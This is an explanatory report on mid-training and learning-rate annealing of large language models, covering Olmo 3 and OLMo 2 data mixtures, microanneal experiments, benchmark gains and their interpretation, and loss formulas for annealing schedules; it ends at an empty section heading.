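# Capability jumps from mid-training and annealing on curated high-quality data

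## What is mid-training, and what does the model see during it?

Mid-training is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It comes after pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words of mostly web text, and before the steps that turn the model into an assistant. Developers keep the same training method but use fewer ordinary web pages and more mathematics, code, worked solutions, and questions with answers. They also usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to zero over the course of mid-training. Test scores often rise steeply during this stage, sometimes by tens of points, but one cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model has become more able or only better at taking the tests.

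### Tokens, loss and learning rate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, a program compares those probabilities with real text. Suppose the text reads "water boils at 100 degrees" and the model, having received the first four words, gives "degrees" a probability of 0.5. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, here −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Had the probability been 0.05, the loss would have been about 3.0. The program averages the loss over a batch of some millions of tokens and then adjusts all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output:

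new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

For each weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, which is why the update has a minus sign. Optimizers used in practice rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate plays the same role. Developers normally raise the learning rate from zero over the first few thousand steps and then lower it slowly. Lowering it toward zero at the end of training is called annealing, or cooldown, and tends to improve a model even when the data stay the same.

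The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The base model is the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and mid-training, before anyone has tuned the model to follow instructions. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as in an exam paper.

### One model from start to finish

Most developers say little about what goes into mid-training. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the data sets of the models that disclose them, and the table has five rows. The fullest public record since then is that of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

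The pretraining mixture contained 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. To select those pages, the team started with 252.6 billion documents and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the learning rate rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell to a tenth of that over roughly 1.4 million steps.

Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens, or 1.7% of the pretraining amount. The model was still trained to predict the next token. The learning rate went back up to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly seven times its value at the end of pretraining, then fell linearly to zero in fewer than 48,000 steps. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran this stage twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two sets of weights.

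A third stage, of 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger, completed the base models by teaching them to handle passages of 65,000 tokens instead of 8,000. Two thirds of its text came from the mid-training mixture again. Post-training then consisted of supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which for tasks such as mathematics rewards answers that a program can check. For the larger model, the whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, including a day and a half of mid-training.

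### The mixture

The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each source. The following totals for each type of source are calculated from the list in Ettinger and colleagues.

| Type of text | Share of pretraining | Share of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76% | 27% |
| Academic PDFs | 14% | 5% |
| Code | 7% | 20% |
| Mathematics | 3% | 19% |
| Questions and answers | none | 14% |
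| Reasoning traces | none | 8% |
| Instruction data | none | 6% |

"None" is slightly too strong for the pretraining column. The classifier that ranked web pages by quality was trained with instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations as its examples of good text, so it favored pages that resembled answers to questions. But the team did not deliberately include task data until mid-training.

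The invented samples below show how the types differ. They all cover the same fact, that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so that only the form changes.

Most of the web pages come from the top tenth of the pretraining pool by quality score, and a smaller part comes from a new crawl of scientific and educational sites.

We camped at 3,000 metres and the pasta took a long time to cook. Water boils at about 90 °C up there, so it needs a few more minutes than the packet says.

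The PDFs are largely academic documents, which software has converted to plain text.

Boiling points recorded at five stations between 400 m and 3,100 m fall almost linearly with altitude, by roughly 1 °C per 300 m.

Half of the code comes from GitHub files with some teaching value, and half from Python files that another language model rewrote for style and efficiency. In half of the GitHub documents, the team hid a passage in the middle, and the model had to predict it from the text on either side.

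```python
def boiling_point(altitude_m):
    """Approximate boiling point of water in °C."""
    return 100 - altitude_m / 300
```

Nearly all the mathematics data is synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote or rewrote it. To make one source, TinyMATH, the team started with the 7,500 training problems from the MATH benchmark. They had a model generate 100 similar problems for each, then solutions in Python and conversations in English about those solutions. The team reused the largest source, at 10.7 billion tokens, from the previous model, OLMo 2. OLMo 2's developers had built that data with the GSM8K benchmark in mind.

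> Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and 1 °C lower for every 300 metres of height. Lena's hut stands at 2,400 metres. At what temperature does her water boil? 2,400 / 300 = 8. 100 − 8 = 92. The answer is 92.

For the question-and-answer text, models turned Reddit threads on academic subjects into multiple-choice items, and Wikipedia passages into reading-comprehension questions.

> Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain? A. The air is colder. B. The air pressure is lower. C. The water is purer. D. The sunlight is stronger. Answer: B

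Each instruction example pairs a task with its response. The examples come from Flan, a collection of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions, and from Tülu 3, a set the institute had assembled for post-training. The team separated each task from its response with blank lines instead of the special markers chatbots use, because models trained on the markers later produced them during tests.

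> Rewrite for a ten-year-old: "Reduced atmospheric pressure lowers the boiling point of water."
>
> High on a mountain the air presses down less, so water starts to bubble before it gets as hot as it would at home.

Finally, reasoning traces are written-out solutions that include the detours. Stronger models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced many of them. The team removed traces that were empty, truncated or heavily repetitive. For one source, where a program could check the results, they kept only traces that ended correctly.

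> The hut is at 2,400 m, so the change is 2,400 / 300 = 8 degrees. That gives 108. No, the boiling point falls with height, so I should subtract, which gives 92. At sea level the rule gives 100 − 0 = 100, which is right. The answer is 92 °C.

By the team's labels, about 58 billion of the 100 billion tokens are synthetic. Several of the samples look a lot like test questions, and this is intentional. Ettinger and colleagues say they wrote TinyMATH to raise the score on MATH.

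### Why the small sources wait

TinyMATH has 1.14 billion tokens, which would have been 0.02% of the pretraining text. Raising its share to one percent would have meant repeating it about fifty times, and repetition stops helping well before that; the team capped web text at seven copies. In mid-training, a single pass makes TinyMATH a little over one percent of the text. A source can therefore matter in mid-training even if it is too small to matter in pretraining, so the team considered a source for pretraining only if it could yield enough tokens to have an effect at that scale.

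Developers can't easily make more of the good material, because a strong model has to write every token and the supply depends on seed problems or web pages worth rewriting. When Ettinger and colleagues ranked mathematical sources by score gain per token, smaller sources tended to rank higher. TinyMATH ranked first, followed by rewritten web mathematics, with large collections of natural web mathematics last.

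The team also had an experimental reason for adding task data late. Task data have an outsized effect on test results, so including them in the pretraining mixture could have obscured the smaller differences the team needed to measure, such as those between two ways of filtering web pages.

Web pages and PDFs still make up about a third of the tokens, to keep the mixture from differing too much from the pretraining data.

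### How a base model takes a test

Three tests come up often in work on mid-training. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of 57 subjects.

A base model only continues text, so the tester has to write a prompt whose natural continuation is an answer. For GSM8K, Ettinger and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its working and final number, followed by a ninth without a solution. The model continues in the same format, and a program extracts its final answer and compares it with the correct one. Only an exact match counts, so the model gets no credit for sound working if it makes a mistake in the last line. MATH works the same way with four solved problems.

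Since the model picks its tokens partly at random, the testers sample several answers to each problem, eight for GSM8K and four for MATH. The ordinary score is the average share of these answers that are correct. The testers can also use the same samples to compute pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A problem the model solves once in eight tries counts as one eighth of a correct answer in the ordinary score, but as fully solved in pass@8.

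The model answers MMLU questions without writing out its reasoning. The prompt contains five questions with their answer letters, followed by a new question, and the testing software checks which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25%.

A score can therefore rise for several reasons. The model may have become better at arithmetic. It may instead have learned the question and answer formats common in such tests; this report calls the resulting gain format familiarity. Or the training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. To guard against misreading a gain, developers use a held-out test, which they do not consult while choosing the data. The Olmo 3 team reserved four, including a harder version of MMLU and a separate set of mathematics problems.

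### The microanneal

A full mid-training run is too expensive a way to find out whether one data set is any good. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, introduced a cheaper trial that they called the microanneal. The recipe is short:

1. Choose the source to be judged, or a small group of sources.
2. Mix it with about the same quantity of general web text.
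3. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint, train on this mixture as though it were a real mid-training run, lowering the learning rate in a straight line over the smaller number of tokens.
4. Test the result.

The team ran 19 of these on a total of 130 billion tokens, fewer than the 150 billion used in the three 50-billion-token runs for their 7-billion-parameter model. They measured progress in mathematics on 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and held out the rest.

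One weakness of the original recipe is that it introduces new data while lowering the learning rate, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ettinger and colleagues therefore added a control. Their standard microanneal uses 5 billion tokens of the target source and 5 billion of web text, and they compare it with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, so they can attribute the difference to the source. They did not always use this control. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources in 80 microanneals and settled on five, but they measured the published gains against the checkpoint before annealing, so those gains include any effect of the falling learning rate and the extra web text.

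A microanneal also cannot show how sources work in combination. To test this, the Olmo 3 team ran five rounds of full 100-billion-token trials, adding the sources that had done well on their own at each round. They then briefly instruction-tuned the resulting models to see whether the gains remained.

### The name and its borders

Developers used mid-training before it had that name. Walsh and colleagues trace the idea of training in several stages with the same kind of objective to 2020 work by Gururangan and colleagues. They cite three 2024 models for the value of saving particular data until late: their own institute's OLMo-0424, Databricks' DBRX, and Meta's Llama 3. They trace the term "mid-training" to 2024 publications by OpenAI and by Abdin and colleagues, who built Microsoft's Phi models.

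The term "mid-training" has no single settled meaning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the developers of phi-3.5 used it for a phase of adding multilingual and long documents, those of Yi-Lightning for a transition with a controlled shift in the data, and those of OLMo 2 for annealing on a selected mixture. Mo and colleagues count extending the model's context as part of mid-training, while the Olmo 3 team treats it as a separate stage. Here the term means the shorter stage after the bulk of pretraining, which keeps the same next-token objective but uses a more curated data mixture.

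Mid-training is similar to continued pretraining, which usually means training an existing model further on text from one field, such as medicine or law. Tu and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that mid-training is a planned step in building a general model, keeps some of the earlier data so that the model does not forget, and continues the learning-rate schedule of pretraining. The last criterion is unreliable, since the learning rate for the smaller Olmo 3 model jumped sevenfold between pretraining and mid-training, so retained web text is a better sign of mid-training.

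The boundary between mid-training and fine-tuning is also blurry. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the next token, and the two stages can share data. The Tülu 3 set, which the institute had made for fine-tuning, supplies 1.1 billion tokens of Olmo 3's mid-training. The stages differ mostly in proportion, since supervised fine-tuning data consist entirely of tasks and responses, while in mid-training such material is a small part of a mixture that still contains a great deal of ordinary text and code. Reinforcement learning is more clearly distinct because it rewards whole answers.

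The length of the stage varies just as much. According to token counts that Mo and colleagues collected, the small Chinese model MiniCPM annealed on 20 billion tokens after a trillion of pretraining, a proportion close to that of Olmo 3. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 trained on one trillion tokens in this stage after eight trillion of pretraining, and Apple's foundation model on one trillion after 6.3 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed 30 trillion tokens of general text with 5 trillion richer in science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, nearly as many tokens as Olmo 3's entire pretraining. The survey describes this 5-trillion-token stage as part of pretraining, though given its contents it could also be called mid-training.

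## How large are the gains, and for which models and tests?

Scores can rise by more than 40 points on the tests that developers had in mind when they chose the data, but by only a few points on most other tests.

### OLMo 2 before and after

Walsh and colleagues tested four sizes of OLMo 2 after pretraining and again after mid-training. Each cell below gives the two scores in that order, and the column heads give the model size in billions of parameters.

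| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| DROP | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| MMLU | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| AGIEval | 24.5 → 36.3 | 44.6 → 50.4 | 48.2 → 54.2 | 56.8 → 61.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.1 → 16.1 | 27.4 → 31.0 | 31.2 → 35.1 | 38.5 → 43.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 |

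In DROP, models answer questions about a passage, often by counting or doing arithmetic. AGIEval collects questions from exams written for people, such as college entrance tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

The 7B model solved about a quarter of the GSM8K problems before mid-training and two thirds after it, a rise of 43 points. It gained 3 to 6 points on AGIEval, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, which the developers did not use when choosing the data. Walsh and colleagues also list GSM8K as a held-out test, but it is better thought of as a target, because they used it to help choose the mathematics data and included its training questions in the mixture.

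The developers consulted both DROP and MMLU, but the 7B model gained 20 points on DROP and only 4 on MMLU, so consulting a test does not guarantee a large gain on it. One likely reason is that MMLU covers many separate facts, and 50 billion tokens can include only some of them, whereas a method for solving word problems carries over from one problem to the next.

After mid-training, the 7B model averaged 62.9 over all ten tests that Walsh and colleagues ran, higher than the 58.9 that the 13B model averaged before mid-training. On GSM8K, even the mid-trained 1B model beat the 13B model's earlier score. Mid-training made up for smaller size less well on tests of factual knowledge. The 7B model only matched the 13B model's earlier score on MMLU and stayed two points below it on TriviaQA.

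Some of the 1B model's 17-point gain on MMLU may come from learning to take multiple-choice tests. The model started at 26.9 on MMLU and 24.5 on AGIEval, about what guessing would score on a test with four options. But it already scored 50.1 on TriviaQA, which requires written answers, so it evidently had a good deal of knowledge that it could not use to choose the right letter.

Scores on a few tests hardly changed at any model size. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

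### How few tokens it took

The developers pretrained the 7B model on about 4 trillion tokens. Each mid-training run used 50 billion, or 1.25% as many. They averaged the weights of three such runs, so mid-training used 150 billion tokens in total, or 3.75% of the pretraining count. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged four runs, three of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion.

Averaging the models from separate mid-training runs contributed little to the 7B model's gains. Ettinger and colleagues later retested OLMo 2 stage by stage on a composite of GSM8K, MATH and GSM Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. The 7B model scored 12.7 before mid-training, between 40.4 and 41.4 after each of the three separate runs, and 41.7 after averaging. A single pass over 50 billion tokens therefore produced nearly all of the gain. Averaging helped the 32B model somewhat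 more, adding about two points on the same composite.

The same tests suggest that the choice of data determines which skills improve most. OLMo 2's developers focused on mathematics and used very little code in mid-training, and the 7B model's composite score for code rose only from 7.1 to 10.4. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues made code a fifth of the mixture, and the 7B model's scores rose from 19.8 to 31.9 on code and from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics. Its MMLU score rose by 4.6 points, about as much as OLMo 2 7B's.

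### A comparison with an equally long run

Before-and-after scores, like those from microanneals without a web-text control, include any progress the model would have made on ordinary text. *Does your data spark joy?* (Blakeney, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that avoids this problem and that Walsh and colleagues cite as a precedent. The researchers trained a 7B model at the software company Databricks on one trillion tokens, then returned to the checkpoint at 800 billion tokens and repeated the last fifth of training with different data.

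For this second ending, they dropped the largest and least filtered web crawl, which had supplied a third of the text. They raised the share of code from 22% to 35% and that of specialized sources, such as Wikipedia, from 7% to 35%. Both versions of the model trained on the same number of tokens, so the difference between them comes from the mixture. The version that used the new mixture for the last 20% of training scored 6.9 points higher on MMLU, 8.3 on GSM8K and 6.2 on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

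These gains are much smaller than OLMo 2's on GSM8K, partly because of the control and partly because the two teams used different data. OLMo 2's data was aimed at GSM8K. Walsh and colleagues also compared several mixtures over runs of equal length, as the next section describes.

Blakeney and colleagues varied the length of the final phase as well. The columns below show what share of training used the new mixture.

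| Test | None | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Language understanding | 61.5 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Average of six skill areas | 35.4 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |

Most of the MMLU gain came by 5%, and the score peaked at 10%. Mathematics and code kept improving through 30%, though more slowly toward the end, while language understanding fell by about a point. The team judged 10% to 20% the best compromise. They argued from the later declines that using the new mixture from the start would produce a worse general model, but they did not test this.

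Blakeney and colleagues repeated the 10% run without its mathematics data. GSM8K fell to 11.4 and MMLU to 29.7, both below the scores of the model that kept its original mixture, so text that looks better than a web crawl does not always improve a model. They conclude that the mathematics sources had supplied most of the model's mathematical ability. They may be right, but reading comprehension also fell, from 37.0 with the original mixture to 26.5, and the missing mathematics doesn't obviously explain that. Perhaps a model whose MMLU score is this close to guessing can lose points just by becoming less reliable at giving answers in the expected form.

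### Do larger models gain less?

In 2024, Meta annealed its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the training questions from GSM8K and MATH to measure their effect. Its scores rose by 24.0 on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH. The gains were negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model, which Meta took as a sign that its largest model reasoned well enough without training on questions from the same source as the tests.

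Meta published no figures for the larger model's gains, so it is hard to say how close to zero they were. On GSM8K there may have been little left to gain, since the finished assistant scored 96.8 after post-training. This explanation fits MATH less well, because the finished assistant scored 73.8 and the base model presumably had at least as much room to improve. The trial used only the training questions of these two tests, so it doesn't show that a full mid-training mixture does nothing for a large model. Meta itself finished pretraining the 405B model by annealing on high-quality data, which excluded the training sets of common benchmarks.

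In OLMo 2, too, the gain on GSM8K shrinks with size, from 43 points at 7B to 38 at 13B and 23 at 32B. Much of this is a ceiling effect. The 32B model already solved 56% of the problems before mid-training, so it could have gained 44 points at most. A fairer measure is the share of wrong answers that mid-training removed:

share removed = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

Measured as the share of errors removed, the gain was nearly the same at 7B (57%), 13B (60%) and 32B (52%). If anything, this measure understates the 32B model's gain, because the problems it still failed were probably the harder ones. The 1B model's share was 42%, lower than that of any larger model, although its gain in points was the second largest.

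Tests on which scores are further from the maximum are a better guide. On MMLU-Pro, the gain grew slightly with model size, from 3.6 points at 7B to 4.8 at 32B. Ettinger and colleagues report MATH scores by training stage for several model families whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. Marin comes from a Stanford project, Apertus from a Swiss consortium, and K2 V2 from the open-model group LLM360. The last column counts all tokens between the two scores, including those from every run that went into an average.

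| Model | MATH before | MATH after | Gain | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.6 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 0.15 trillion |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13.6 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 0.6 trillion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 41.4 | 29.2 | 0.1 trillion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 26.7 | 46.9 | 20.2 | 0.2 trillion |
| Marin 8B | 4.7 | 23.9 | 19.2 | 1.6 trillion |
| Marin 32B | 9.7 | 36.8 | 27.1 | 1.1 trillion |
| Apertus 8B | 7.3 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 3 trillion |
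| Apertus 70B | 13.4 | 17.5 | 4.1 | 3 trillion |
| K2 V2 70B | 27.2 | 50.0 | 22.8 | 2.7 trillion |

The larger model gained more in the OLMo 2 and Marin families and less in the Olmo 3 and Apertus families. Having less room to improve does not fully explain the smaller gain of Olmo 3 32B, since mid-training removed 28% of its errors, compared with 33% for the 7B model. Still, gains do not generally shrink with model size in these results, which go up to 70 billion parameters. K2 V2 has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo 3 32B, but it started mid-training at almost the same MATH score and gained slightly more.

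None of these pairs isolates the effect of model size. The 32B version of OLMo 2, for instance, was pretrained for longer than the 7B version, and its mid-training runs were at least twice as long. The results also exclude the very largest models, and none of the tests covers agentic coding, in which a model works through a software task over many steps by editing files and running programs. Success on short math problems may not reliably predict gains on such tasks.

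### What a skewed mixture costs

A larger share of one kind of text in a mixture means a smaller share for the rest. Ettinger and colleagues tested how much this matters with two lopsided versions of the Olmo 3 mixture, each 100 billion tokens long. One contained extra web pages, questions with answers, and instruction data, but no mathematics, code or reasoning traces. The other contained extra mathematics, code and reasoning traces, along with web pages, but no questions with answers or instruction data.

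| Composite score | Mostly questions and web | Mostly mathematics and code | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling gaps in code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |

Compared with the final mixture, leaving out the questions and instruction data raised scores by 3.5 points in mathematics and 4.4 in code. It lowered them by 3.9 points on multiple-choice science, 7.8 on other multiple-choice subjects, and 7.2 on written answers. Leaving out mathematics and code instead improved no question-answering composite by more than 0.7 points, and it lowered the mathematics score by 30. Including a moderate amount of mathematics and code therefore seems to reduce question-answering performance very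 little, but the loss grows when a developer pursues the last few points in mathematics and code.

The model scored near zero at filling gaps in code because, without the mid-training code, it was never trained on the documents with hidden passages.

The trade-offs are smaller for single sources. In microanneals, Ettinger and colleagues compared the multiple-choice items made from Reddit threads with an equal amount of web text. The items raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered MATH from 6.1 to 4.5. Two sets of reasoning traces more than doubled both MATH and HumanEval, with HumanEval rising from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Losses of about a point in a single short run could be noise, although they are consistent with the larger experiment.

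When the team removed all instruction data and reasoning traces from one of its trial mixtures and kept the total number of tokens the same, every composite score fell. The mathematics score dropped from 48.7 to 43.1, and even the score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell by 1.7 points.

A later stage can also undo part of the gain. Olmo 3's training on long passages drew mostly on the mid-training mixture, yet the composite mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 at 7B and from 69.7 to 61.4 at 32B. The finished 32B base model kept only 13 of the 21 points it had gained during mid-training. K2 V2's score for written answers fell from 77.1 to 69.4 in the first of its four late stages and recovered to 75.6 by the end.

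### Mid-training with trillions of tokens

Olmo 3 shows that late training on one or two percent of the tokens can still produce large gains, but several newer models used a trillion tokens or more for this stage, as Nemotron-4 and Qwen3 had earlier. Apertus used 3 trillion tokens after 12 trillion of pretraining, and K2 V2 used 2.7 trillion after 12.3 trillion.

A longer stage does not ensure a larger gain. Apertus 8B improved by less than 6 points on MATH after 3 trillion tokens, while Olmo 3 7B improved by 29 points after 100 billion. The Olmo 3 team wrote some of its data to raise that score, so the number of tokens matters less than how closely they resemble the test.

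Soofi S, a German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium, is an even larger example. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining the model on 20 trillion tokens, then training it on about 6.6 trillion tokens of selected text. The team lowered the learning rate over the first 5 trillion tokens of this second stage and held it low for the rest. During the stage, the model's score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The team also tried training on another 0.3 trillion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero, but found no clear further improvement and discarded the result.

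Mid-training can be even longer relative to pretraining. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models that pass their input through each layer twice. They used 1.26 trillion tokens of selected data for mid-training, and they report the length of pretraining as 3 trillion tokens in one place and about 2.28 trillion in another. Mid-training was therefore between 42% and 55% as long as pretraining. They call this stage annealing, but they kept the learning rate constant throughout so that the late data would have as much effect as possible.

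Stages of this length are practical because good synthetic data have become much more plentiful. Both teams drew heavily on datasets that NVIDIA has published. One of these, a collection of instruction-style examples in science, code and mathematics, supplied 351 billion tokens to Gao and colleagues' mixture. That is more than three times the size of Olmo 3's entire mid-training mixture.

With so much material available, developers have less reason to save it for the end. Droste and colleagues devoted about a fifth of Soofi S's pretraining mixture to instruction data, reasoning data and mathematics. Its scores at the start of mid-training therefore already included some of the benefit that OLMo 2's developers had saved for the last 50 billion tokens. A smaller rise in such a model doesn't necessarily mean that the selected data helped it less.

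## How much of the gain comes from the learning rate and how much from the data?

The change in scores from before to after mid-training reflects both a falling learning rate and new data. The OLMo 2 team separated the two effects by lowering the learning rate while training on several data mixtures. The falling rate accounted for most of the improvement on multiple-choice tests, while the improvement on GSM8K came from mathematics data.

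### Why the loss falls when the learning rate falls

The training program calculates each gradient from one batch of text, so it always differs somewhat from the gradient over all the data. This random error, or noise, keeps a model from settling at the lowest loss it could reach.

The effect is easiest to work out for a model with one weight, w. Suppose that the best value of w is 0 and that the loss above its minimum is

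L(w) = ½hw²

where h measures how sharply the loss curves upward. The true gradient is hw. The batch adds an error ξ, which averages zero and has variance σ². With a learning rate of η, each step gives

new w = w − η(hw + ξ) = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

The first term pulls w toward 0, and the second knocks it off course. After enough steps the two effects balance, and w scatters around 0 with a variance V that stays the same from one step to the next:

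V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²

Solving for V gives ησ² / [h(2 − ηh)], which is close to ησ²/(2h) when ηh is small. The average of L is ½hV, so

excess loss ≈ ησ²/4

The excess is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of it. With h and σ both equal to 1, for example, the exact excess falls from 0.0263 at a rate of 0.1 to 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01 on the same data.

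Using the low rate from the start would be much slower. If w begins at 10, its average takes 22 steps to drop below 1 at a rate of 0.1, and about 230 steps at 0.01.

### The river valley

A real model has billions of weights, and its loss is far steeper in some directions than in others. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Training makes lasting progress by moving the model downstream, while noise pushes it up the hillsides. The loss is the height of the river at the nearest point plus the model's height above that point.

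For a simplified valley with a straight river, Wen and colleagues proved that progress downstream depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. The extra height is proportional to the current learning rate, as in the example with one weight. A high rate therefore moves the model downstream quickly but keeps it high on the hillsides, and much of its progress shows up in the loss only when the rate falls.

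This picture helps explain a schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proposed for the model of the same name. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training, and falls quickly at the end. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate smoothly from its peak to the end of the run, so developers have to fix the length of the run in advance. When Hu and colleagues tried the new schedule on a model with 36 million parameters, the loss fell slowly while the rate was constant, then dropped sharply during the decay and ended as low as in the cosine run or lower. Decaying over 10% of the tokens was enough, but 2.5% was too short.

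Measurements inside larger models also fit the valley picture. In the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM, the weights changed most per step before the decay, when the loss was hardly improving. In a smaller model, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions once the decay began, as they would if the model were descending one hillside instead of bouncing between two hillsides.

Wen and colleagues tested the picture more directly by blending checkpoints. They trained a small GPT-2 model at a constant learning rate, took the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss formed a valley, lowest somewhere in the middle. When they repeated the last 5 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, the loss along the line declined smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second. The line covers only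 one direction in a space of 124 million dimensions, so other landscapes could produce the same curves.

Wen and colleagues also hypothesize that the valley comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. Some tokens are nearly certain given the preceding text, as in a statement of fact, while others have many plausible alternatives. They modeled this with an invented language of cities and their residents' names. They proved that the sharpness of the loss for a city is one minus the sum of the squared name probabilities, so it is higher when names are more varied. A city where 95% of people are called Ken and the rest share one other name has a sharpness of 0.095. A city with ten equally common names has a sharpness of 0.9. The model learned the predictable names while the learning rate was constant, and improved its probabilities for the varied ones as the rate decayed. If real text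 behaves similarly, lowering the learning rate mostly refines a model's guesses among plausible words and adds few facts.

### A formula for the loss

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted a formula to loss curves from training runs in which the data mixture stayed the same throughout:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

Here L(s) is the loss on held-out text after s steps, and L₀ is the level it approaches over a very long run at a constant learning rate. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, and A and α determine how quickly the loss falls as S₁ grows. S₂, the "annealing area," measures how much the rate has dropped and for how long, and C converts it into a reduction in loss.

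S₂ is the sum of a quantity m over all training steps. This quantity starts at zero, and each step multiplies it by λ, a constant slightly below 1, then adds the amount by which the learning rate has just dropped. Because m decays slowly, each drop in the learning rate keeps lowering the loss for many steps.

One of the fits by Tissue and colleagues has a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 0.999:

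L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

Suppose that a run lasts 20,000 steps, and ignore the warmup. The formula then gives the following results for three schedules.

| Schedule | S₁ | S₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate throughout | 4.00 | 0 | 2.828 |
| Linear fall to zero over the last 500 steps | 3.95 | 0.043 | 2.812 |
| Linear fall to zero over the last 2,000 steps | 3.80 | 0.114 | 2.787 |

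The longer decay makes slightly less progress because S₁ is smaller, but the S₂ term more than makes up for it. At a constant learning rate, the model would need about 30,000 steps to reach the same loss. The 500-step decay, which is 2.5% of the run, gives well under half the benefit, in line with what Hu and colleagues found.

The best of these schedules lowers the loss by 0.041, or 1.4%, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the correct next token from 0.50 to about 0.52. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a similar, constant improvement of about 2.45% from annealing for models that generate text by gradually removing noise from it.

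*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* later refined the formula, keeping the sum of learning rates but describing the effect of the decay with additional power laws. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) still uses the annealing area, with a λ of 0.996, for models trained on images and text.

Lowering the learning rate to zero helps even when the data doesn't change. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) compared a linear decline to zero with the common practice of stopping at a tenth of the peak. A 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with the decline to zero than after 200 with the usual schedule.

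### Annealing OLMo 2 on different data

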